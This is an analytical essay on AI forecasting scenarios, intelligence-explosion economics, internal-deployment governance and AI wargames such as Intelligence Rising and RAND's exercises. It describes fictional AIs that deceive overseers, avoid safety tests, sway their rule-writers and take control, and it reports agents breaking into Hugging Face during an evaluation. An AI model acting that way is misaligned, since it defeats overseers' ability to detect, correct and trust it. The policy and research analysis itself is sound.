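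In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project responds to calls to "beat China" with the pseudonymous writer Gwern's question, "Then what?" Suppose America wins the AI race by a year and China begins an emergency programme to catch up. America could sabotage that programme, sell China the technology, or grow rapidly for a year and then face an equal. Anyone who recommends winning the race should be able to say which of these would happen and whether it would make anybody safer.

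### Testing a policy with a story

Gwern's question is an example of what the group called scenario scrutiny in October 2025. This means trying to write a plausible story in which a policy makes the world better, and seeing where the story stops being plausible. The method tests one proposal in depth, whereas planners who use scenario sets look for ways to cope with many futures.

The group tests the method on AI liability, the idea that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause. It starts from the point in *AI 2027* where OpenBrain must decide what to do with Agent-4. OpenBrain may lose control of a misaligned AI if it carries on, but it gives its lead to a Chinese rival if it shuts Agent-4 down. The writer supposes that Congress passed a strict liability law in 2026 and asks what OpenBrain would do differently.

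The law would perhaps help very little. It deters a company through the expected cost, which is the chance of harm times the chance that a court can make the company pay times the damages. For a product accident with a 10% chance of happening, a 90% chance of payment and damages of $10 billion, the expected cost is $900 million, enough to get any board's attention. After an AI takeover, no court could collect damages, so the expected cost is zero. The law also does nothing about the Chinese rival. It might have prevented some risky public releases earlier in the scenario, but it doesn't solve the problem OpenBrain faces now.

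A supporter could reply that the law should make OpenBrain buy insurance before it uses Agent-4, so that the danger is priced while an insurer can still collect the premium. That would be a better proposal, and the group wants scenarios to prompt such improvements. A supporter could also object that the story is the wrong test, because liability is meant for accidents and misuse. The group accepts this, and suggests that advocates of a modest policy write a story in which it matters, then ask how much they had to distort the plot to make it matter. A policy that passes this test isn't necessarily good. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint in a bid for a building contract, which a client should demand but which isn't enough to win the job.

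### The promised plan

The group had said that its next big scenario would show how it thought the US government should act. *AI 2040: Plan A* followed on 9 July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, about a year before companies would otherwise have fully automated AI research. They make AI research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each side could destroy the other's computing power if the agreement broke down. Even with the delay, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

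The AI Futures Project says it applied scenario scrutiny to its own plan, and asks critics to compare the plan with other actual plans instead of an ideal one. The group means to predict only the plan's consequences, not its adoption, which is the step many readers doubt most. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the sudden cooperation of world leaders to a fairy tale, and the group's own equilibrium test raises the same doubt. A story that starts from an agreement can't show that anyone would sign it, but it can still test whether the agreement would last and what else it would need, as the group found with verification.

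A reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* wondered who such documents were for, since policymakers would find much of the content too strange to be persuasive. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he was aiming for careful analysis and hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something more compelling.

### Readers and what they did

*AI 2027* reached policymakers. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the scenario has had millions of readers, including the US vice-president, J. D. Vance. Vance said in 2025 that he had read it and was worried, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. He is the most powerful known reader of any of these scenarios, but nobody has traced a particular government decision to his reading.

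Other uses were smaller. CFG, a European think tank, asked the team for feedback on its own scenario study. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, lists *AI 2027* among its planning resources but describes it as something other than a single prediction, which doesn't match how Kokotajlo's team presented it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* uses "AI 2027 worldview" to mean the belief that automated research will cause a surge in capabilities and a range of dangers. The AI Futures Project co-wrote that post, so it isn't evidence of independent adoption.

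*AI 2027* mostly publicised known dangers when it described automated AI research, the theft of models and a race with China. It made them more specific by putting them in order and attaching numbers that people could check. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had described all three the year before in *Situational Awareness*, which policy circles read widely, according to The Star. The attention *AI 2027* received does not show that it discovered a danger.

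Alexander gives the best evidence that working on the story changed somebody's mind. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he lists beliefs that he revised. The first is that he now expects AI to frighten people through hacking before it frightens them through biological weapons. Later events fit this prediction fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic had both strengthened their biological safeguards by the end of 2025, but Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release in 2026 because of concerns about hacking. Although the idea was new to Alexander, Hendrycks had already raised AI-assisted hacking in a comment on Kokotajlo's 2021 post. Alexander had also spent months working with specialists in AI forecasting, and he might have learned the idea from them even if they had never written a story.

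## Automated AI research inside companies

In *AI 2027*, AI systems cause the sudden jump in progress by doing AI research inside one company. The idea dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also wanted it to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, so he had already noticed the alignment problem.

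Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", later treated the intelligence explosion as a question about growth rates, asking what return a machine gets when it reinvests its intelligence in making itself more intelligent. I. J. Good assumed that this return is high when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles

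Suppose a company needs 12 months to double the efficiency of its software, so that it can do twice as much with the same computing power. The better software makes its AI systems better researchers, so the company's research is now 1.5 times as fast. But the company has already used up the easiest improvements, so the next doubling takes more work. The table shows how many months each doubling takes, depending on how much more work it requires than the last.

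| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 40 |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 1.8 times as much | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 | 89 |

In the top row, each doubling takes 80% (1.2/1.5) as long as the one before. If every doubling sped up this way, the company would complete infinitely many doublings in 60 months. In the bottom row, the AI systems also become better researchers with each doubling, but progress slows. This could happen even if the company no longer employed any human researchers.

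Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, correct Good on this point. Full automation of AI research isn't enough for an explosion, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than the AI systems get better at finding them. They therefore ask when progress would keep accelerating with no increase in human staff or computing power. Their answer uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. In the simplest version, progress accelerates if

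(effect of existing software on new discoveries) + (effect of software on AI capability) × (effect of AI capability on new discoveries) > 1

Suppose the first effect is 0.4, so that making software 1% more efficient leads by itself to 0.4% more discoveries a year. Suppose the same efficiency gain also makes the AI 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.5% to discoveries. The sum is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8, and growth fades. If each 1% of capability added 1% to discoveries, the sum would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate. Without AI's contribution, only the first term remains, and economists have found it to be well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Those industries needed ever more researchers to keep growing at a steady rate.

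Computing power limits how much AI can speed up AI research, because researchers have to run experiments as well as think. If a team spends half its time thinking and programming and the other half waiting for results, an AI that thinks and programs instantly will only double the team's speed. *AI 2027* accounts for this limit. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. By June, they improve ten times as fast as they would without AI, but computing power still grows at its usual rate, so overall progress is only about five times faster.

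AI may also be good at improving some parts of a system and bad at improving others. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. If that step becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. If it becomes a hundred times cheaper, the total is still $50.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They also cite evidence that many past algorithmic improvements helped mainly in very large training runs. A company that discovered ten years' worth of such improvements in a month would still have to build the data centres to get most of the benefit. Construction could be slow, since American opponents of data centres blocked at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

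Revenue could relieve some of these shortages. Companies earn more from more capable AI and can use the money to buy more chips, though this loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software.

The software loop requires only an AI that is good at improving algorithms, so it could accelerate while AI remained mediocre at most other work and economic statistics barely changed. Anyone watching the wider economy for signs of an explosion might see them very late, so it matters who has access to information inside the company.

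### Who knows about Agent-2

To write *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project had to decide who could use the best model, who knew about it and who was checking it. In the scenario, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public in January 2027 because its safety team has found that the model could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped, and because the company would rather use it for research. By May OpenBrain also has Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, and has released neither model, while the public is still arguing about what a system two generations older can do. In July OpenBrain sells Agent-3-mini, a weaker and cheaper version, after giving it to outside testers for a week.

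The only people who know what Agent-2 can do are the team working on it, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and a large number of Chinese spies. When the government later demands security clearances, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear they might talk. Nobody tells the UK's AI Security Institute about Agent-2. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the institute before deployment, but the agreement defined "deployment" as release outside the company.

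That detail is probably the most useful thing in *AI 2027* on the subject. An official wouldn't know what to do with a general warning about secrecy, but could respond to this one by reading the definitions in an agreement before signing it.

The scenario also describes what happens when AI systems do the safety research. OpenBrain follows a plan that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever proposed in 2023, when they were at OpenAI. It tries to align one model with existing methods, tests whether this worked, and then has the model help align its successor. But training can reliably reward honesty only where somebody can check the answer. Agent-3 becomes honest about well-defined technical questions, and on everything else it learns to say what sounds good. Humans need several days to check one day of its work, so they rely on Agent-2, a less capable model, to supervise it.

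Agent-3 then tries to train Agent-4 to follow OpenBrain's rules. It fails for much the same reasons as its human employers did, and Agent-4 turns against the company. Agent-3 never plots against anyone, so a reader who expects a treacherous AI at every step could miss how it passes the failure on. AI 2027 says that its account depends on the models no longer reasoning in readable English. If they still did, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be more hopeful.

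### Two other routes to the same worry

Three months before the scenario, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made the general argument about internal use. It objected that AI companies' safety policies, and much of the work of outside testers, including METR, concentrated on checking a model before its release. Crash tests make sense for cars because the danger is mostly to the people who will use them, and a prototype in a locked garage doesn't endanger the public, but an AI model can start writing code and running experiments as soon as its training ends.

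Two weeks after *AI 2027*, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a long report that called the governance of internal deployment a "critical blind spot". The report notes that companies will use their most advanced systems themselves before anyone else can. If those systems reach or surpass human abilities by 2030, as some companies and independent experts think they may, many of their benefits and dangers will appear before any public release. The report reviews how far existing legal frameworks apply to this period, then describes two dangers. In one, a company gives a misaligned system a role in building its successors and loses control of them. In the other, a company gains enormous power without outsiders noticing, as in the AI-enabled coups that Forethought described the same month.

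Apollo found the gap by asking what the law covers, and the AI Futures Project found it by asking who would know about Agent-2. Apollo cites both *AI 2027* and METR, but it could hardly have researched and written such a long report in the two weeks after the scenario appeared. The legal approach is better for identifying which rules need changing. *AI 2027* is more useful to an official who wants to know how much time there would be to act, because it gives a month for every step, though the months may be wrong.

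The scenario therefore publicised the intelligence explosion and sharpened the worry about internal deployment, which METR's post had already raised. The worry was fairly neglected, though, and Apollo Research's *Our current governance efforts* still describes internal deployment as "timely, neglected, and important". Apollo has an obvious interest in saying so about its own field, but METR had made a similar complaint about company policies, including some it had helped to influence.

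### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. The law's central term, "catastrophic risk," covers the period before a model is released, since the risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be very large, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

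Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they deal with such risks. It has to cover a company's internal use of its models and the security of unreleased ones, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Another firm, DLA Piper (2025), notes that internal-use risks include a model getting round the company's oversight. A developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a "material" change, a term the law doesn't define, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

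The public learns much less about any particular model. A developer has to publish a transparency report on a new model only when it makes the model available to a third party, according to Mayer Brown. For models it uses internally, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment. An analysis for the California Legislature says these summaries are due every three months or on another schedule. They are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. This protects trade secrets and details that might help an attacker, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking a company's reasoning.

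OpenBrain's office is in San Francisco, so under SB 53 its published framework would have had to explain how it managed Agent-2 inside the company, as well as how it protected customers. State officials would have joined the small group with some information about the model. But OpenBrain would have assessed its own system, and a summary every three months is slow compared with the pace of the story. Between January and June 2027, AI goes from tripling the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research to multiplying it by ten. Two summaries would cover that whole change, and officials would need to understand that the second was much more alarming than the first.

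METR, Apollo and the AI Futures Project had all raised the issue publicly by the time the law passed, and the timing can't show which of them, if any, persuaded legislators. The duty to report on internal use addresses the gap all three had described, so it counts as uptake of the idea, but nobody can credit the scenario alone.

### How much research does AI do now?

In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and humans still supervise the work. The same month, in "Research acceleration", OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still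 set the priorities.

The share of work an AI leads is different from how much it speeds up the company. Suppose research consists of 100 days of tasks that must be done one after another, and AI does 26 days' worth instantly. The other 74 days' worth takes as long as before, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast (100/74). The real speedup could be larger because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller because somebody has to check the results. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's later estimate was close to a doubling, but its range is wide enough that the pace may or may not have doubled.

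Several other figures point towards faster research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison at Anthropic of how well humans and Claude chose the next step in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code does not always mean more progress. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. This shows that OpenAI finds the systems valuable, but not how much value they add, since a hundredfold increase on a tiny share may still be small.

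In tests, the best models usually beat people who get between 8 and 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they do badly on complicated debugging. This unevenness could produce a temporary burst of progress instead of a lasting acceleration.

### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues used rough numbers to test whether the loop already meets their condition for sustaining itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, Anthropic would have had to get at least 15% more research done just by switching models.

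One estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. In February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI was making engineers any faster. More recently, engineers at Anthropic said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

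The fourfold figure is also probably too high. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Making engineers faster also speeds up research by a smaller factor, because experiments still need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

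That conclusion is sensible, but different assumptions could overturn it, and Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough. The 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of the 16 points, it would be about 19% per point, well above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% would already exceed it. But if research effort has been growing faster than they assumed, as OpenAI's heavy use of AI suggests it might have, the threshold would be higher. A company could quickly settle some of this using its own spending records.

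Forecasters also disagree, though partly about different questions. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, experts put the chance that progress in effective computing power would become three times as fast by 2029 at a median of 20%, and forecasters with strong track records put it at 8%. Because Clark's forecast is about automation rather than acceleration, he could be right even if AI research then matched the bottom row of the table, with machines doing all the work and each improvement taking longer than the last.

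### A pause, and less secrecy than in the story

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the internal deployment of a model. This is the clearest case so far of a company treating its own staff's use of a model as something it may have to stop. A rule that applied only at release would not have required the pause. The same month, the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, which shows that AI agents can cause harm without any customer using them. One pause doesn't show how a company would act if stopping meant losing its lead, which is the choice OpenBrain faces with Agent-4.

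That openness counts partly against *AI 2027*, in which very few people know how much research AI is doing. Anthropic publishes a percentage, and OpenAI announces its automated intern as an achievement. Such progress impresses investors and recruits, so companies have reasons to advertise it, which *AI 2027* may have underestimated. Anthropic did withhold Claude Mythos from the public, much as OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in the scenario, but it published a long description of the model's abilities.

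Still, the secrecy in the story begins only in January 2027, once AI has made the leading company's research much faster than its rivals'. A company may be willing to announce that AI leads a quarter of its research but disclose much less when the details would help a competitor catch up. Some of the most informative figures are already missing. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much any AI company spends on running AI systems for its own research, and little on the computing power used to train models since 2024. They have asked the companies to publish both.

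## Role-playing exercises on advanced AI

Role-playing lets people act out how an AI company's leaders might decide what to do once AI does most of their research, since outsiders can't watch the real decision. In July 2017, Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried a free-form role-play about AI strategy. It grew into a structured game called Intelligence Rising. CSER (*Intelligence Rising*) presents the game as a way for decision-makers to test their assumptions about AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 of these games in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, which they describe as the first study to report results from gaming the future of AI.

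### How a game runs

Two teams in Intelligence Rising play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Most games have eight to twelve players. Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then each team writes down two policy actions in its own words and divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", which shows which AI advances depend on others. Teams may keep their choices secret.

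The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, which gamers call adjudication. She compares the teams' military, cyber and diplomatic power, sometimes rolls dice, and tells the players how the world has changed. The last stage of the technology tree is "radically transformative AI", AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Any team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

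If each of the four teams has three sensible moves, a single turn has 3^4, or 81, possible combinations. An author working alone picks one, probably one that suits the story. A game also follows only one, but nobody chooses it, because the teams commit to their moves before they see one another's. The forum post *Rehearsing the Future* argues that people uncover blind spots by playing both adversaries and allies. Someone playing China will look for ways to exploit an American plan, which the plan's author has little wish to do.

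But the facilitator still has some of an author's power. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, for example, she has to decide on the spot whether Congress and the courts would allow it, and her answer may determine how the rest of the game goes.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. All three facilitators had helped design the game. They were supposed to fill in a form after each session but did so for only 17 games, so much of the study relies on their memory. A fourth author, who had not facilitated, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. The facilitators then listed lessons separately and worked together to sort them into groups.

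This was a reasonable way to collect impressions, but it produced few counts. The study reports that things happened in "most games" or "quite a few games". The three facilitators had also been swapping notes for years, so their shared conclusions aren't independent observations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this.

The most common story in these exercises is a race in which companies hurry towards the most advanced AI and tell governments how much safety matters while neglecting it themselves. Governments respond to the last problem rather than preparing for the next. The game's measure of global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and typically falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Near the end, somebody often steals the leader's research. This happens most readily when one side leads in AI and the other in hacking, a combination the facilitators found surprisingly common.

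No team with transformative AI within reach delayed using it because of safety worries, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players already knew about the dangers of AI, and all five conference games took place at Effective Altruism meetings, where concern about AI is widespread. Players sometimes agreed to pause before any team was close, and those games tended to go better. If real companies behave like the players, they are much more likely to agree to a pause before any of them is close to transformative AI.

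### Players or rules?

All 43 games had much the same rules, so a pattern that appears across them is weaker evidence than it looks. The table separates what the designers built into the games from what the players could decide.

| Pattern | Built into the game | Left to the players |
|---|---|---|
| Governments act too late | Companies keep creating new problems unless governments plan ahead | Some government teams worked on misinformation while companies were automating most jobs |
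| Companies neglect safety | Teams have victory conditions, and safety projects use up research capacity | Nobody delayed a nearly finished system |
| China and its companies act as one | Facilitators let China nationalise companies more easily than the United States | The two teams sat together without being told to |
| American elections upset agreements | Dice decide an election every two turns | How players portray the new president |
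| The team in second place attacks | Teams have scores for military and cyber power | Whether to use them |

The first pattern is the most doubtful finding, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would get ahead of passive governments. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into governing advanced AI, but the study excludes the games that used it. Comparing the two versions would be worthwhile, because if government teams with the policy tree acted earlier, then government teams in the other games were slow partly because players ran out of ideas.

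The attacks by the runner-up depend more on the players, but they also tend to come in the last turn. Players who know the game is about to end have little reason to protect their reputations. Real governments don't know which turn is the last, but one that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance next month may feel much as those players do, so the effect isn't wholly artificial.

The findings about China are weaker. Players playing the Chinese government usually took AI safety seriously, and the facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, say they gradually became more accepting of China winning the race, especially if a treaty protected Western countries' independence. But most of the players were American or European, many were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and no game took place in China, so the facilitators may have learned mainly how educated Westerners imagine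 the Chinese government.

### What the facilitators learned about losing

Researchers had warned about an AI race before the structured game existed, and the study acknowledges that experts in international relations would expect many of the game's patterns. The study is most useful on how the losing side might react. The facilitators became much more worried that a losing state would start a war to stop its rival from using transformative AI. They often saw this happen even when the leader had done careful safety work, because the losing side feared an obedient AI that would spread the winner's values forever.

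A country could therefore solve the alignment problem and still provoke a war. The facilitators came to think that the rivals need an agreement beforehand guaranteeing that the loser will keep its independence and form of government. They also saw that the winner could break its promise once it had the AI. Each side would have to let the other inspect its most secret technology to make sure the promise was built into the AI.

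Preventive war is an old idea, so the game clarified a known problem rather than revealing a new one. The facilitators' change of mind is still decent evidence that playing added to their understanding, because they had known the subject for years before they became more worried.

The game's predictions have had mixed results so far. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected, partly to shock players, and that pace turned out to be more accurate than their own estimates. But they gave the leading roles to large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and start-ups went on to produce many of the best systems. They included Microsoft mainly because it had invested in OpenAI, but assumed OpenAI would remain its junior partner. Their underestimate of start-ups matters because the game is about which companies race and why.

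Four of the games were for AI companies, two for insurers and seven for think tanks or charities. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) brought the findings to a wider audience. The facilitators think many players changed their beliefs, but they base this on conversations during and just after the games. They had not yet published a separate study using surveys and interviews, and they name no policy that came out of a game.

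### An afternoon as the AI

The AI Futures Project's exercise covers a shorter and later period. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event run by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, opens in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee. The older version began in April 2027. The roles include the two governments, the press, and the public. The company's leaders and its safety team are separate roles, so players can act out a quarrel inside the company that a story might mention in one line.

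One participant also plays the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes playing this role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. His session lasted five hours and included eleven other people. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI's abilities grew from round to round. Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's goals, because the organisers don't assume that training instils the intended ones, and the AI turned out to be misaligned.

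Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence and that a real one would make better plans than his. If the humans lose to his plan, they would presumably also lose to a better one, but if they beat him, they might still lose to a real superintelligence. Even a loss shows little if the facilitator simply assumed that the plan would work.

The group reports that every game has cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. Intelligence Rising produced similar events, including Chinese seizures of Taiwan's chip factories in about a third of its most recent games. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it may partly reflect that the two games have similar roles and attract similar people.

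### Two games with opposite endings

One participant played two versions of the AI Futures Project's game that differed in which government was alarmed about AI. In the first, the American government was far more worried and competent than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent one, the American government and companies behaved roughly as people expect, and the AIs won easily.

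The participant attributed this to what each country would get without a deal. Suppose the whole future is worth 100 points and, if talks fail, the United States expects to get 80 and China 5. An American president who proposes a pause can offer China 20 points, and China should accept. A Chinese leader who proposes one must offer the Americans more than 80, unless they too are afraid of an AI takeover, and in this game they weren't. China couldn't even persuade trading partners such as Brazil to support it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

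This is a good argument, but the two results add very little to it. If each game were a coin toss between humans and AIs, regardless of which government was worried, there would still be a one in four chance that humans would win the first and AIs the second. The games also differed in other ways. The AI's player draws its goals at random, and in the second game they included a strong desire for power. Play began only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time to act. Kokotajlo thought China could have pressed for a deal sooner and more aggressively, and he wanted to try again.

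One game can show that an outcome is possible under the rules and how it might come about. In this game, a government understood the danger and acted competently but still failed. A reader who likes the group's *AI 2040* plan should therefore ask what would happen if only Beijing wanted the agreement. To measure how much the worried government's nationality matters, the organisers would have to play each version many times, keeping the AI's goals the same.

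The second game also revealed more specific problems. The companies' safety tests missed the AI's misalignment because they checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided. The AI followed its written rules, but it was so persuasive that it could influence the people writing the next version. During a struggle for control of one company, it mattered who was physically at the computers typing the AI's instructions.

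In the same game, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan more important. If the world has 100 units of AI computing power and Taiwan's factories add 3 a month, an attack that destroys 80 units raises a month of Taiwan's output from 3% of the world's stock to 15%. Whoever controls the factories could then match everything that is left within seven months. A planner who hoped to end a race by bombing data centres might therefore start a fight over Taiwan. Someone writing an essay about either data centres or Taiwan could easily miss this, though nobody has shown that these players were the first to see it.

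Of the three, the exercise has the best record of being used, because it helped shape *AI 2027*. It also has the best candidate for a discovery, the lie detector for checking treaties, although the evidence for that is Kokotajlo's recollection. It sharpened a familiar point about bargaining power. The current version begins in 2028, so there is no outcome to judge yet.

### RAND's simulated Security Council meeting

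The third exercise is about what the American government would do on the day after an AI disaster. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at RAND report on four runs of one scenario in *Infinite Potential*, part of the "Day After AGI" series. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.) Participants play senior members of the National Security Council, a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the group has two hours to agree on advice for the president.

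In the first turn, a huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the attackers turn out to be AI agents that no one controls. They have spread around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, so nobody knows what they want. Afterwards, participants reconsider their first decisions, and some groups discuss what the government could have done years earlier.

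The main difficulty in all four runs was that the right response depended on the culprit.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Uncontrolled AI | Shut down networks quickly all over the world | Essential partner |

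The United States can't mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week. Participants therefore wanted a much faster way to trace an attack by AI, and a private line to Beijing set up in advance. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected.

The participants soon found they couldn't carry out many of their ideas. They wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines but didn't know which ones those were, or whether the government could switch them off. They had no list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. The people best able to study the AI worked for private companies. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the phone and computer networks the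 group was planning to use to organise a response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether to encourage citizens to smash robots.

These gaps are more convincing than the plot because they exist whether or not the attack happens. An official can check now whether the government has a list of machines to shut down. It is less certain how well the participants represented the government. By RAND's figures, only 17 of the 50 places went to current or former officials, and 11 of those were in a single run. In another run, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts.

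Participants in the exercise also can't affect the story. RAND writes the second turn beforehand, so the AI spreads no matter what they advised in the first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would call something like this a decision game, in which players' choices lead to discussion but have no consequences. The fixed story makes the exercise quick to run and easy to compare between groups. But it can show only what participants wanted, such as a tool for tracing attacks, and not whether what they wanted would have helped.

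The participants in RAND's exercise could not have discovered the danger of losing control of AI, because RAND chose that danger for them. The difficulty of tracing cyberattacks was also familiar, but the exercise showed that a wrong guess about an attack's source could turn the United States against the country whose help it most needed. Smith and colleagues do not name any agency that has acted on the results, although serving officials took part and could have taken the ideas back to work. No such attack happened in late 2025 or early 2026, when the scenario was set, but RAND had not offered it as a forecast. The later break-in at Hugging Face targeted a single company, so it hardly tested the advice.

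RAND may let participants in later runs trace the attack quickly. If they still can't agree on what to do, slow tracing was not the main reason earlier participants couldn't agree.

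## Government scenarios on frontier AI

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote a set of scenarios for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. RAND's participants had advised one government on a single disaster, but GO-Science described several futures and left the British government's own actions out of all of them. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is the full account of this first set. It concentrates on "frontier AI", the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

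The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper on the dangers, came out a week before the summit. Its annex, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), introduced the five scenarios. The full report is dated January 2024 but was not public until 28 April 2025, almost four months into the year in which it places its "key turning points".

### Leaving the government out

GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. It listed 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. With two extreme outcomes for each group, there were 32 possible combinations, and experts eventually chose five of them.

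To shorten the list before the vote, GO-Science compared every outcome with every other and looked for pairs that didn't fit together. Rejecting a single pair removes a quarter of the futures (8 of 32), because the pair fixes two of the five uncertainties and the other three can still combine in eight ways.

The table gives GO-Science's scores for the five remaining scenarios, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score for openness means start-ups and open-source developers have powerful AI too.

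| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Openness | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers combine narrow systems into powerful agents, which bring discoveries, accidents and attacks | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Reliable, narrow systems from big companies replace many workers, and the public turns against AI | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
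| AI "Wild West" | Criminals exploit a huge variety of moderately capable systems, some of them from authoritarian states | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A company sells what it calls AGI. Life improves, but nobody can test the system fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress slows, and investors turn to fusion and quantum computing | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

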